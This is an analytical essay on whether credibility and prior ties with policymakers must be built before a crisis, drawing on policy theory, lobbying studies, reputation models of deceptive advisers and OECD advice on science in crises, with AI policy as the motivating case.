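# Credibility and relationships with policymakers as slowly built assets

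## What does it mean to call credibility and relationships assets built in advance?

Credibility and personal relationships are two of the main ways outside experts influence governments. Ministers, legislators and their staff cannot check most of the technical advice they receive, and they have time to hear only a few of the people who want to give it, so they rely a good deal on people they know and believe. This is why experts are commonly advised to build trust, reputation and contacts early, because nobody can build them once a crisis has begun.

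Emergency managers, science advisers and political campaigners all give this advice, and in recent years people who work on AI policy have taken it up. A blunt version appears in gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a 2026 essay for people who want governments to act on the risks of AI. The essay argues that when Congress legislates in a crisis, the content of the law depends almost entirely on existing proposals, existing relationships and people whom officials already trust. It presents this as a hypothesis and adds that very little work exists on how advocates should prepare for such moments.

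### The terms

Credibility is an official's belief that an adviser is competent and honest, held firmly enough that the official acts on the adviser's word without fully checking it. Access is the ability to get an official's time and attention. People often confuse the two. A woman buying a used car might let her brother-in-law call during dinner and talk for half an hour about which model to get, then follow the advice of a mechanic she sees once a year by appointment. The brother-in-law has access without credibility, while the mechanic has credibility but little access. The same happens in government when officials meet with a well-connected lobbyist but discount his figures, or when a respected scientist can't get a meeting.

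A prior tie is a working or personal relationship between an adviser and an official that existed before an issue became urgent. It can be slight, and in *Relationships are Key to Preparedness*, the emergency manager Riecker (2026) counts even familiarity from a couple of meetings. A prior tie usually brings some access, but it brings credibility only if the official thought well of the adviser after their earlier dealings.

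Institutional reputation is credibility that belongs to an organisation and can outlast the people who earned it. For example, a mayor who orders an evacuation based on a national weather service forecast is relying on the service's reputation, and has probably never met the forecaster on duty.

A crisis here means any period in which officials must decide quickly on a matter they are unprepared for, whether or not it is a disaster. A policy window is a short period in which a problem has political attention and governments can adopt proposals on it. The two often coincide, but a window can also open because a statistic has worsened or because policy in a related field has just changed.

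### How far credibility resembles an asset

An orchard is an asset that takes years to grow and then yields fruit. Its owner can cut it down for timber, and it declines if nobody tends it. Credibility looks similar. An adviser builds it through years of accurate briefings and benefits when an official calls and acts on the advice. One badly wrong forecast can destroy much of it. Neglect reduces it more slowly, which is why Government Technology, a magazine for American public officials, tells emergency managers to maintain relationships after exchanging cards. The retention rate measures the speed of this decline. It is the share of a relationship's or reputation's value that remains after one year without new investment.

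In AI policy, the political scientist Dafoe (2020) made the comparison explicit in *AI Governance*, describing research as a way of supplying assets to whoever will later make the important decisions, whether they are heads of state, generals or company executives. These assets include written answers to questions and "credibility, authority, and connections" for the experts themselves. Dafoe guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of research on AI governance comes from things other than the written product, though this is one researcher's estimate about his own field. On this view, a report that changes nobody's mind may still have been worth writing, because officials might now call its author.

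Credibility and relationships differ from ordinary assets in several ways. Nobody can buy credibility outright. Money can pay for a lobbyist, a conference or a research institute, and these may produce access, but an official who suspects that someone is trying to buy their good opinion will probably think less of that person. Nobody can count credibility either, and an adviser learns how much they have only by asking an official for something. A contact list doesn't measure it because, as Riecker points out, the list's value lies in the relationships with the people on it and not in their phone numbers. A new colleague who receives a copy of the list therefore doesn't get most of its value.

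Using credibility may also increase it. Selling stored grain leaves less of it, but an adviser who gives good advice in a hard week may end up with more credibility than before. The common recommendation to save credibility for an important moment assumes that using it depletes it, so the recommendation is mistaken if use mostly builds credibility.

Credibility is also an odd asset because its owner doesn't hold it. As defined above, it is a belief in someone else's mind, so it is lost when that person leaves office. Its value also depends on how many rivals are competing for an official's limited time. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists on AI in Washington. If they all spend the next year building relationships with congressional staff, they cannot all get more of the staff's time.

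### Where the claim comes from

Emergency managers have a very old adage, according to the consultancy Booz Allen, that "the time to exchange business cards is before a disaster." *Lessons Learned from the 2019 Nebraska Floods*, which draws on interviews with organisations that responded, includes an example. A worker from a state anti-hunger group recalled that relief work in the town of Fremont had been under way for a couple of months before a large national organisation realised it could ask the group for ice, refrigerated trailers, licensed truck drivers and volunteer coordinators.

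A decent directory would have solved that problem, but it would not have created trust. Governing, a magazine on state and local government, points out that firefighters can learn a technique from a manual but find it much harder to trust someone they have never met. So the saying covers two benefits, knowing what another party can do and believing what they say. It also comes from a friendlier setting than politics. Relief organisations in a flood want roughly the same thing and welcome more help, while advisers to a government compete for a few meetings and some want opposite laws.

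Craig, a former director of the UK Government Office for Science, reported from a 2021 conference that governments in the pandemic had drawn on trust and capability built in "peacetime". But Craig also noted that the United States struggled despite having an established advisory system. The OECD's *Scientific Advice During Crises* recommends regular contact between scientists and crisis managers.

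Campaigners more often quote the economist Milton Friedman. In the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, he wrote that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that what people then do depends "on the ideas that are lying around". He saw the job of economists like himself as developing alternatives to existing policy and keeping them available until the politically impossible became inevitable. Friedman was talking about ideas that anyone, even a stranger, could pick up. He didn't discuss in this passage who carries them or whether officials know that person.

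Two years later the political scientist John Kingdon developed a similar idea into a theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarize it in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, policymaking consists of three largely separate streams: problems competing for officials' attention, proposals that specialists inside and outside government work on, and politics. Occasionally a policy window gives policy entrepreneurs a chance to join them. Kingdon described these entrepreneurs much like investors. They put in "time, energy, reputation, and sometimes money" (quoted in Luetjens, *A primer on policy entrepreneurs*) and hope for a return later.

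Preparation matters in this theory because windows are short. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) observe that attention often lurches to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch, and that most windows close before anyone can use them. But it is mainly the proposal that has to be ready. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, list what an entrepreneur needs for success: a persuasive story about the problem, a solution that exists before the entrepreneur draws attention to the problem, and a moment when policymakers will listen. They expect entrepreneurs to keep up broad networks, but they don't list knowing the deciding official as a requirement. Luetjens also says that entrepreneurs can gain credibility through expertise or by gathering a coalition, and a newcomer could do either.

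Kingdon's theory is also hard to reconcile with long-lived ties because it grew out of an older model of organisations in which participation is fluid, meaning that people move in and out of a decision. If that is right, the official an adviser has cultivated may no longer be involved when the window opens. The theory is also more widely known than tested. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited it, of which 334 passed their check for actually applying it. They repeat an earlier review's complaint that scholars use Kingdon's terms but define them differently.

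Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, moved the emphasis from ideas to people. In 2020 GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, described much of the field's work as preparation for a "constitutional moment", a chance to create institutions that last. Dafoe gives a fuller argument, which partly contradicts Friedman's. Dafoe thinks a plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead is almost certain to fail, because too much depends on details nobody can foresee. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped others see the danger coming, but the attempt at international control of atomic energy in 1945 and 1946 depended on technical facts, espionage and the temperaments of a few officials. Such a moment calls for experts who can make a new plan and whom decision-makers already trust enough to consult. Friedman's stock of ideas may be enough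 if proposals stay useful for years, but if they become outdated quickly, as they might with a technology that changes every few months, the credibility of the people who can rewrite them matters more.

In a July 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the journalist Ezra Klein said that lawmakers in a crisis pick up the ideas that are around, but only from a source they trust and have some relationship with. He gave the example of a think-tank report that perhaps seven people read, five of them the congressional staff who have to work on the issue. Klein thought experts would need to move to Washington and spend years building these relationships.

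Recent writing on AI applies the claim to institutions. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) looked at the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that governance after a crisis works best when it can use institutions and expertise that already exist. They want governments to set up their AI safety institutes in advance as credible public authorities with formal powers in a crisis. This is an argument for building institutional reputation, and it could be sound even if personal contacts matter little.

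gabsherm's examples are closer to the personal version, and they are weaker than they first look. The bank rescue of 2008 grew from a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew on more than 80 recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public. The PATRIOT Act used surveillance proposals that predated the attacks of September 2001. All three support Friedman's point about ready proposals. But as gabsherm acknowledges, the laws came out of relationships inside government, so they tell an outside expert rather little. They are also cases in which a law passed. Well-connected people with a finished draft who got nowhere don't appear.

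### Three claims in one

The advice to build early packs together three claims about the world, and each could be false while the others are true.

1. Prior ties decide whom officials listen to in a crisis.
2. Advisers cannot form such ties, or earn the trust that goes with them, quickly enough once the crisis has begun.
3. Ties and trust that advisers formed earlier last until the crisis comes.

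The claim that ties decide who gets a hearing is the hardest to test, because people with ties to officials also tend to be competent. A health ministry may call the same virologist again because it knows her, or because she is the best in the country, which is also how it came to know her. Useful evidence has to separate these explanations, for instance by comparing equally qualified people, only some of whom knew the officials. Ties might also only help an adviser get heard sooner, rather than decide whether she is heard at all, and that would justify a much smaller investment in building them.

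If relationships determine whose advice policymakers take, but an expert can form them within two weeks through a mutual acquaintance, then it makes sense to do good work and get an introduction only when it is needed. A single clear case of a stranger becoming a trusted adviser within weeks would show that this is possible, and the question would then be how often it happens.

Suppose relationships determine who gets a hearing and take years to form, but fade soon after people stop maintaining them or end when officials change jobs. Building them early then helps only if the crisis comes soon or the adviser keeps maintaining them. The usual advice to build early assumes that relationships determine who gets a hearing, take years to form, and last, but most people who give it argue only for the first claim.

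### What kind of test 2023 was

The British and American governments suddenly needed expertise on AI in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Members of one sitting Congress proposed more than 80 pieces of AI legislation, according to LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*. Officials had to form views quickly on a subject few of them knew, so the year fits the broad sense of crisis given above.

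However, it was not a disaster. Petridou and colleagues say a crisis is usually marked by threat, time pressure and uncertainty. In 2023 there was plenty of uncertainty, but the threat lay mostly in the future and the time pressure was mild. AI had not caused a bank to collapse or filled a hospital with patients. That July, Klein said attention had already dropped over the previous couple of months, and he expected Congress to legislate only after something had gone wrong.

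Officials had months to look around in 2023, and newcomers had months to introduce themselves, which limits what the year can show about a sudden disaster. Even if strangers won trust that year, they might not be able to do so in a week when the power grid is down. If officials relied on old acquaintances even with months to spare, they would plausibly rely on them more with only days. But a disaster also exposes failure, which a surge of interest does not, and Petridou and colleagues note that events of this kind can open the debate to new contestants. The advisers whom officials knew best before a disaster may be the ones who told them not to worry. Nobody in 2023 had to answer for an AI catastrophe, so the year cannot show whether old ties survive one.

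## Why would officials under pressure turn to people they already trust?

Much of the recent evidence on why officials might rely on people they already know comes from Britain. *Government and academia* (McAlary, Grama and Sigdel, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 30 current and former senior officials, academics and "knowledge mobilisers", whose job is to connect researchers with policymakers. McAlary, Grama and Sigdel all work for the Institute for Government, a British think tank that also published a case study on officials' networks of outside experts. The interviews call for some caution because they record what people say about their own habits, and few knowledge mobilisers would call contacts useless. They also concern academics, who usually want different things from officials than lobbyists do. Still, the interviewees gave specific reasons for relying on people they knew.

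### Finding the right expert

An official who needs an expert must first find out who the experts are, which takes time. *Rapid policy making* (Dzimwasha, Davison and Hodgkin, 2025) found that officials sometimes have less than a day. The study used a survey of 135 policy civil servants and 32 interviews to examine urgent work that is not a genuine emergency, such as when a minister suddenly wants something to announce.

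Officials have plenty of offers of help. British universities had at least 46 units for engaging with policymakers by 2022, and a national network for this work has more than 120 member institutions. McAlary and colleagues think this growth has partly made things harder, because officials want a clear way into universities and face many overlapping ones. Officials also often struggle to identify the genuine experts in a field, according to the Institute for Government's *Government and academia* case study on expert networks.

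Officials can avoid most of this work by calling someone they already know, who may not even need to know the subject. A hydrologist asked about landslides can say within a minute which geologist to call. The Institute for Government lists this kind of quick referral as one use of personal networks.

But this weakens the case for every expert to cultivate officials. If the difficulty is finding the right expert, officials need to know only a few well-connected people in each field, who can refer them to a geologist they have never met when a landslide happens. A good directory would also meet some of this need, and the Ministry of Justice, for example, maintains a network of more than 400 academics.

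### Checking a stranger

The official can't tell from the geologist's name whether to believe her. He lacks the expertise to judge her papers, which is why he needs her, and a professorship doesn't guarantee good judgement. If he has used an adviser before, he can go by how that person's earlier advice turned out. The following example uses invented numbers to show roughly how long such a record takes to build.

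Suppose the official thinks an adviser is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, so the odds that she is reliable are 1 to 1. A reliable adviser is right on checkable questions 90% of the time, and an unreliable one 60% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, the official multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 whenever she is right and by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 whenever she is wrong.

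| Record so far | Odds that she is reliable | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No answers yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 right | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| 7 right | 17.1 to 1 | 94.5% |
| 8 right | 25.6 to 1 | 96% |
| 8 right, then 1 wrong | 6.4 to 1 | 87% |

If the official wants to be more than 95% sure before he acts on unchecked advice, the odds must pass 19 to 1. Seven correct answers in a row fall just short, so he needs eight. One error cancels out more than three correct answers. If a question whose answer he can later check comes up once a quarter, an adviser who makes no errors needs two years to earn his trust.

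Most good advisers would take longer. A reliable adviser has only a 43% chance of getting eight questions right in a row, and if she gets one of the first eight wrong, she can't pass 95% until the twelfth question, a year later.

The two-year estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. If the questions are so easy that reliable advisers get 95% of them right and unreliable ones get 90%, the official needs 55 correct answers in a row, which would take almost 14 years. A recommendation from someone he trusts can shorten the wait. If it raises the starting odds to 4 to 1, he needs only four correct answers instead of eight. An emergency might also produce a checkable forecast every day, so that eight correct answers take eight days. This may help explain why strangers in a temporary team sometimes come to trust each other quickly. By this arithmetic, trust builds slowly only where officials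 and advisers rarely deal with each other.

### Speaking frankly

To get useful help, an official often has to admit what the government doesn't know. The Institute for Government found that established relationships let officials be frank about gaps in their evidence, which is often hard for people working on sensitive policies.

An expert who knows nobody in a government department may never hear about a question they could answer. British departments publish lists of questions on which they want research, called areas of research interest. But McAlary and colleagues found that departments are sometimes less willing to be open about gaps in their knowledge that are immediate or politically sensitive, and use the lists for longer-term needs instead.

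Fear of leaks can also stop officials from consulting outsiders at all. One official told Dzimwasha and colleagues that a team had kept the full details of a policy from the people it affected because "we didn't know what they would do with the information". The team changed the legislation without testing the changes with those people, who then threatened legal action, and officials had to make further amendments in a week over the holidays. The people affected were interested parties rather than neutral experts, but a trusted contact among them might have caught the problem earlier. In cases like this, officials may get no outside advice unless they already know someone they trust.

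### Clearance and contracts

Officials can't share some information with advisers, however much they trust them. Security clearance is a formal check that a person must pass before seeing certain government material, and the Institute for Government found that officials hesitate less with academics who already hold it. *Policy making in a crisis*, the institute's guide for civil servants, prompts them to ask whether the outsiders they could reach at short notice have the right clearance. Without it, even a leading expert might be kept out of a meeting.

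Clearance comes from the state, however, so a scientist can hold it without having met anyone in the department that suddenly needs her, and an adviser whom everyone there likes may lack it. Dzimwasha and colleagues suggest that departments set up panels of on-call academics who hold clearance and have signed non-disclosure agreements. A department could fill such a panel with people none of its officials know personally.

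Paying for advice causes similar delays because formal procurement is often slow, so officials ring a trusted contact who can give them a rough answer. According to McAlary and colleagues, slow procurement is also one reason many departments now prefer to do more analysis themselves. Here too, the government has found ways round the problem that don't depend on personal relationships. It keeps lists of pre-vetted suppliers, and civil servants who want to evaluate a policy can get advice from a standing panel of specialists without a long procurement process.

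Procurement rules often loosen in a real emergency. During the pandemic, the Department for Transport wanted to know whether people were complying with travel restrictions, but outside London it normally collected bus travel data only once a quarter. It arranged for Ticketer, which supplies bus ticketing systems, to share data that gave it hourly estimates. The Institute for Government reports that they set this up far more quickly than they could have in normal times, and credits a willingness to get data by whatever means necessary. Slow procurement therefore favours old contacts most when work is urgent but not an emergency, which was roughly the situation in the scramble over AI in 2023.

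Existing links did matter in other emergencies. A former senior official at Defra, the British ministry for the environment, food and rural affairs, told the Institute for Government that bringing in outsiders during a crisis was "easy" because the department knew whom to call. During the 2008 financial crisis, the government relied on existing relationships to quickly assemble a team that included people on loan from banks, law firms and the financial regulator.

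Formal arrangements can serve the same purpose. After a 2001 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in livestock, the government set up several expert forums, and Dzimwasha and colleagues say these gave officials rapid access to evidence they trusted when the disease returned in 2007. The government contained the second outbreak far more effectively, but it also activated its emergency committee within hours and had contingency plans ready, so the forums don't fully explain the improvement.

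### Why a good record can mislead

An adviser with clearance, a long record of being right and the official's home number may still lie to him when it matters most. In *A Theory of Credibility*, the economist Sobel (1985) analysed this problem with mathematical models in which one person must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain.

1. An adviser is either a friend, who wants the official to decide well, or an enemy, who wants him to decide badly. The official doesn't know which.
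2. In each round the adviser learns a fact that the official needs, and either reports it truthfully or lies. The official makes a decision and then finds out whether the report was true.
3. A friend always tells the truth, so a single lie exposes an enemy and ends her influence.
4. An enemy who tells the truth helps the official today, which she dislikes, but he will trust her more tomorrow.
5. She therefore tells the truth while little is at stake, and lies when a decision comes up that matters much more than the ones likely to follow. Sobel calls this cashing in on a reputation.

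Suppose someone could gain 1 by lying about a small matter and 20 by lying about a large one. If she tells the truth about eight small matters, she gives up at most 8 and gets her chance to gain 20.

The official can work this out too. If he expected every enemy to wait for the big decision to lie, he would be very suspicious of everyone that day, and the enemies would gain little from their years of good advice. So in the model's equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy, some enemies lie early and others wait.

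The earlier odds example omits this danger because it assumes that bad advisers make more mistakes. A patient enemy with real expertise would be right 90% of the time on small matters, just like a reliable adviser, so correct answers can't help the official tell the two apart. Suppose he initially gives an adviser a 50% chance of being reliable, a 45% chance of being incompetent and a 5% chance of being a patient enemy. After eight correct answers, the chance that she is incompetent falls to 3%, but the chance that she is an enemy rises to 9%. He can be only 88% sure that she is reliable, and no number of correct answers will take him past 91%. Credibility requires both competence and honesty, and a track record is much better evidence of competence than of honesty.

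Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, tested a version of Sobel's model, mostly on students in Paris. Each pair played 20 rounds, and the fifth round counted five times as much as any other. One in five advisers was a computer that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more when the person they advised did badly. In the main version, about 28% of the human advisers told the truth for four rounds and then lied in the fifth, twice the share that the standard theory predicts. They averaged 361 points over the first five rounds, compared with 292 for those who lied sooner. Among players who had seen no lie in the first four rounds, 57% followed the advice more and more closely through the fifth, while only 24% became more cautious when the stakes rose.

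In another version, Ettinger and Jehiel told these players what the human advisers stood to gain. The deception still earned more than lying early in the first two games, but not significantly more in later games. Officials may therefore be able to protect themselves if they know an adviser's interests and have some experience of deception. However, students playing for about 15 euros are in a very different position from ministry officials, and few real advisers want an official to fail at everything. A more realistic danger is a company that gives a ministry accurate technical briefings for years and then misleads it about the one bill that would cost the company a lot of money.

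Sobel's official finds out afterwards whether the adviser told the truth, but often nobody can. If an adviser says a measure has a 30% chance of preventing a bank run, neither outcome proves her wrong. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2020) ran an experiment in which experts made announcements to investors, who could detect some lies afterwards but not others. When experts could build a reputation, they told fewer detectable lies but just as many deniable ones. Much of the advice officials need in a crisis consists of rough probabilities and guesses about what would have happened otherwise, so an adviser's record of accuracy on checkable facts gives them little protection against being misled on these questions.

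### The same voices

Relying on familiar advisers can also lower the quality of a decision, even when everyone is honest. The Institute for Government warns that overreliance on familiar contacts "privileges the same voices" and holds back newer ideas. McAlary and colleagues see a risk that the government deals mainly with senior researchers at established institutions, who are easier to reach and have had time to build networks. Dzimwasha and colleagues found that senior officials inside government often staff urgent projects by asking around, which is faster but can narrow the range of backgrounds and expertise on the team.

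As a second illustration, suppose an official has a yes-or-no question and three old contacts, each of whom is right 80% of the time. They trained together, read the same journals and always agree, so asking all three is no better than asking one. Three strangers who are each right only 75% of the time, but who reach their views independently, will give him a correct majority 84% of the time, so he would do better to ask them. His old contacts may also make him overconfident. If he started with no view and mistakes them for independent sources, their agreement will make him more than 98% sure of an answer that has an 80% chance of being right.

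Concern for her record can also make an adviser more cautious. In the odds example, one error lowers her credibility more than three successes raise it, so she has to be right about 77% of the time to keep it from falling. If she suspects something alarming but is only 60% sure, she has a reason to keep quiet, even though the official would probably want to know.

The Institute for Government finds that in a crisis governments become more open to outside expertise but tend to rely on a small group of well-established voices and hear little challenge. During the pandemic, the British government relied heavily on its Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies. The group's modelling was useful in informing health measures, but critics say it depended too much on uncertain assumptions and captured social behaviour and frontline experience poorly. The group was a formal committee, so familiarity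 may not have caused these weaknesses, but the case shows that easy access to eminent scientists doesn't guarantee a wide enough range of evidence.

An official with little time could still find an unfamiliar contact by asking a familiar one who in the field thinks she is wrong. That takes one more phone call, though it works only if she knows her critics and is willing to recommend them.

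## Do studies of lobbying and science advice show that prior ties matter?

Lobbying records help separate the effect of knowing an official from the effect of being good at the job, which is hard to do with interviews. Since 1995, American law has required lobbyists to disclose their clients and what those clients spend. Politicians sometimes leave office for reasons unrelated to the abilities of former staff who became lobbyists, so economists can see how a lobbyist's revenue changes when she loses a tie but keeps her abilities.

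### What a lobbyist loses when a senator leaves

Many American lobbyists used to work in Congress. LegiStorm, a company that sells data on Congress, counted 866 members and staff who moved into lobbying in 2025. Critics say these people sell their contacts. Lobbyists often reply that they sell expertise. In a survey that Salisbury and colleagues published in 1989, they rated knowledge of policy and procedure above personal connections. Their fees don't show who is right, because a clever staffer would probably earn well as a lobbyist even without useful contacts.

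Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, avoided this problem by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. They found that a lobbyist's revenue fell by 24% when that senator left office. An earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), put the typical loss at about $177,000 a year, which implies earlier revenue of roughly $740,000 a year. These sums are what clients paid for the lobbyist's work, not the lobbyist's salary.

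When a senator retires, a lobbyist who used to be her aide knows as much about farm subsidies as he did the day before, and he is just as good at drafting an amendment. The main change is that she no longer has a vote. If clients had been paying only for his skill, they would have had no reason to leave.

Blanes i Vidal and colleagues, in *The Power of K Street*, report that lobbyists' revenue fell suddenly, by more than 25%, in the half-year after the senator they had worked for left office. If weak staffers had worked for weak senators and both careers were declining together, revenue would have fallen gradually, starting before the senator left. Revenue also fell sharply in a small group of cases where the senator left unexpectedly, so lobbyists and clients had little chance to prepare.

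The loss was larger when the departing senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees. In an early version of *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, former staff of House members suffered a similar loss only if the member had been senior or powerful. This fits the idea that clients were paying to reach people who could help them.

The fall in revenue shows that the tie was worth a lot, but not how much of its value was access and how much was credibility. A former aide can probably get his old boss on the phone, but she may also trust him, and he knows how she thinks and which arguments annoy her. These advantages all come from the earlier relationship and lose most of their value when she leaves office.

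The 24% figure also doesn't measure how much contacts matter in general. Some of the remaining 76% may come from the lobbyist's ties to other politicians, so contacts as a whole could be worth more. But an adviser who has met a senator twice at conferences should expect much less than a former employee, because a senator sees her staff's work every day and has many chances to check it.

Revenue recovered little over at least three years, which suggests that lobbyists found the lost tie hard to replace. Former staff were also more likely to leave lobbying after their old boss left Congress. The weak recovery gives some support to the claim that people can't form valuable ties quickly. But a lobbyist can't become another senator's former aide without going back to work in Congress, so the difficulty of replacing that tie is weak evidence of how fast an outside expert could earn an official's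 trust.

In *Shadow Lobbyists*, d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2023) studied former members of Congress and senior staff who joined lobbying firms without registering as lobbyists. The law allows this if they spend less than 20% of their working time for a client on lobbying. The firms' lobbying revenue rose by 10–20% when such people joined. In the best-known case, the law firm Alston and Bird hired Thomas Daschle, a former Democratic leader in the Senate, as a policy adviser in 2004. Its lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million that year to $6.6 million the next.

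A firm might earn more after any hire because it has more staff. d'Este and colleagues checked this by looking at unregistered employees who had never worked in Congress, and found no comparable gain. But people who have worked in Congress know how it operates as well as who runs it, and this comparison can't separate the two. The evidence from departing senators is stronger because a lobbyist's general knowledge of Congress stays the same when a senator leaves.

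### Following the politician or the subject

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, used records of about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008 to examine whether lobbyists switch issues when a politician they know changes committees. For example, if a health care lobbyist's friend moves from a health committee to a defence committee, the lobbyist can stay with health or follow the friend to defence. The economists couldn't observe friendships, so they counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaign.

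When a politician took up new subjects, lobbyists connected to that politician were more likely than others to start working on the same ones. Their overlap on new subjects was 17% to 77% greater, depending on what the economists held constant, and the stricter comparisons gave the smaller figures. Lobbyists followed politicians of their own party to new subjects but not those of the other, and generalists followed more than specialists did.

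Clients also paid more for connections than for expertise. Other things equal, they spent 8–10% more on a piece of lobbying if the team included someone connected to a relevant politician, and 3–5% more if it included a specialist in the subject. Bertrand and colleagues also estimated what each lobbyist added across many teams, and found that specialists earned no premium, while lobbyists connected to at least five politicians earned 6–10% more.

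Politicians do seem to want expertise, though. Among the lobbyists connected to a typical politician, about 26% of the specialists belonged to the opposite party, compared with about 17% of the generalists. This difference makes sense if politicians want information, because two knowledgeable people with opposite biases can check each other's exaggerations. Politicians who only wanted to exchange favours with allies would have little reason to cross party lines more often for specialists. But specialists from the other party were only 7.6% of a politician's connected lobbyists, while generalists from the politician's own party were 59.1%.

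The measure of expertise is crude. Bertrand and colleagues called a lobbyist a specialist if at least a quarter of her work each year, by value, was on the same subject. Someone who always lobbies on energy therefore counts as an expert even if she has little technical knowledge of it. The low premium for specialists may be weak evidence of how officials would treat a leading scientist.

Donations are an imperfect sign of a relationship too. Of 127 lobbyists with relatives in Congress, only 38.6% had donated to the relative's campaign, so the measure misses most of these close ties. It may also reflect the effect of money instead of friendship. Bertrand and colleagues reply that the median donation was only $500, and that if this were enough to create a valuable connection, other lobbyists would donate too and the premium would disappear.

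They also found that former congressional staff were not significantly more likely than other lobbyists to work on the subjects their old bosses handled. They suggest that some of these connections may have lapsed, or that working for a politician doesn't always lead to a lobbying relationship. Some of the ties must have stayed valuable, since former aides lost a lot of revenue on average when their senators left, but having worked together doesn't guarantee a useful tie.

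Bertrand and colleagues think connected lobbyists probably earn more because they bring reputation, credibility or political savvy to the information they pass on. They quote John Boehner, a Republican congressman, who said in 2006 that many lobbyists were "complete mysteries" to members of the House. Without long-standing personal relationships, he said, members couldn't tell the honest ones from the rest. This is a politician's own account of why he dealt with people he knew. He may have been too confident that such relationships reveal who is honest, since Sobel's model shows that a dishonest adviser can also maintain a good relationship for years.

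### Getting a meeting without knowing anyone

In the summer of 2013, a liberal American organisation called CREDO Action emailed 191 offices in the House of Representatives to ask for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. About a dozen local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns, would attend each meeting. According to Kalla and Broockman in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, the organisation told a random third of the offices that the visitors were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. The emails were otherwise the same.

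| Meeting obtained with | Offices told "donors" | Offices told "constituents" |
|---|---|---|
| The member or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official, including those above | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone in the office | 51.6% | 56.7% |

The supposed donors didn't get more meetings, but the people they met were more senior. The numbers are small. About eight offices in the donor group offered a meeting with the member or chief of staff, compared with three in the other group, which was twice as large. A difference that big would still arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

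In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman point out that these donors were not well known to the legislators and their staff. The emails didn't give the donors' names or suggest that they had donated to the member. Strangers can therefore get access to senior people in Congress at short notice if the office thinks they might be useful. This weakens the claim that prior ties decide who gets a hearing, at least for a half-hour meeting.

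But getting a meeting is much easier than being believed. Only nine legislators agreed to sponsor the bill during the study, the same proportion of each group. Kalla and Broockman say this is too few to show whether the better meetings had any effect. They also cite a survey of research on campaign money in which more than 75% of the studies were inconclusive or reached opposite conclusions. An expert who wants officials to see her as neutral would probably be unwise to introduce herself as a political donor.

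The result also makes the lobbying studies a little harder to interpret. If the word "donor" alone can get someone a better meeting, some of the premium that Bertrand and colleagues attribute to relationships may come from donations. But getting one meeting is very different from earning a lasting premium in fees, so their argument about the $500 donation remains fairly strong.

### What people say about the use of research

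Research on science advice relies mostly on people's own accounts. Innvær, Vist and colleagues (2002), in *Health policy-makers' perceptions of their use of evidence*, reviewed 24 studies covering 2,041 interviews. In 13 of the studies, health policymakers said personal contact with researchers helped them use evidence, and in 13 they said the same of timely, relevant research. They named a lack of personal contact as an obstacle in 11 studies, and mutual mistrust in eight.

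Oliver, Innvær and colleagues (2014) updated this work in *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers*. They found 145 new studies, still mostly about health but some about fields such as criminal justice and traffic policy. People again said that collaboration and good relationships between researchers and policymakers helped. The most common complaints were that good, relevant research was hard to get and that it arrived too late.

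Similar answers from people in different places and fields are somewhat reassuring. But these reviews mostly count what people report, so if contact comes up in 13 of 24 studies, that doesn't show what share of the use of research it explains. An official may remember the professor she had lunch with and forget the report by a stranger that her staff summarised for her. People who are interested in research may also be more likely both to use it and to know researchers.

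Such self-reports can differ from behaviour. In the 1989 survey, lobbyists rated their knowledge above their contacts, but clients in the later study paid a larger premium for contacts. Officials could also misjudge themselves, in either direction. A randomised trial in the US Congress does not rely on self-reports, but few of the studies in these reviews offer comparable evidence.

Personal contact and timeliness may also overlap. A researcher who talks to a ministry every month might hear in March that the minister will make a decision in June, and finish her work by May. A stranger with better results might not publish them until July. If contact helps mainly because researchers learn when to send their work, a ministry could get much of the benefit by publishing its timetable. This would help less if officials also need to know a researcher before they will believe her.

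### The OECD's advice for times of calm

The OECD's 2018 report *Scientific Advice During Crises* makes 13 recommendations, which appear in the OECD's *Improving the use of science advice in international crises*. Several concern relationships. The OECD recommends that governments maintain and test their advisory systems in "times of calm", that scientists and crisis managers practise together in drills, and that people be able to move temporarily between research and crisis management. It also recommends that countries share lists of contact points and provide emergency funding that international science networks can draw on quickly.

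According to the OECD, informal networks can be critical early in a crisis, or when the crisis doesn't fit the structures governments have prepared. It cites clinical research networks, which often help officials understand what is happening in a public health emergency. The OECD therefore sees personal ties and formal arrangements as complements. Crisis managers can look up whom to call in a protocol, but it may not cover a disaster nobody expected.

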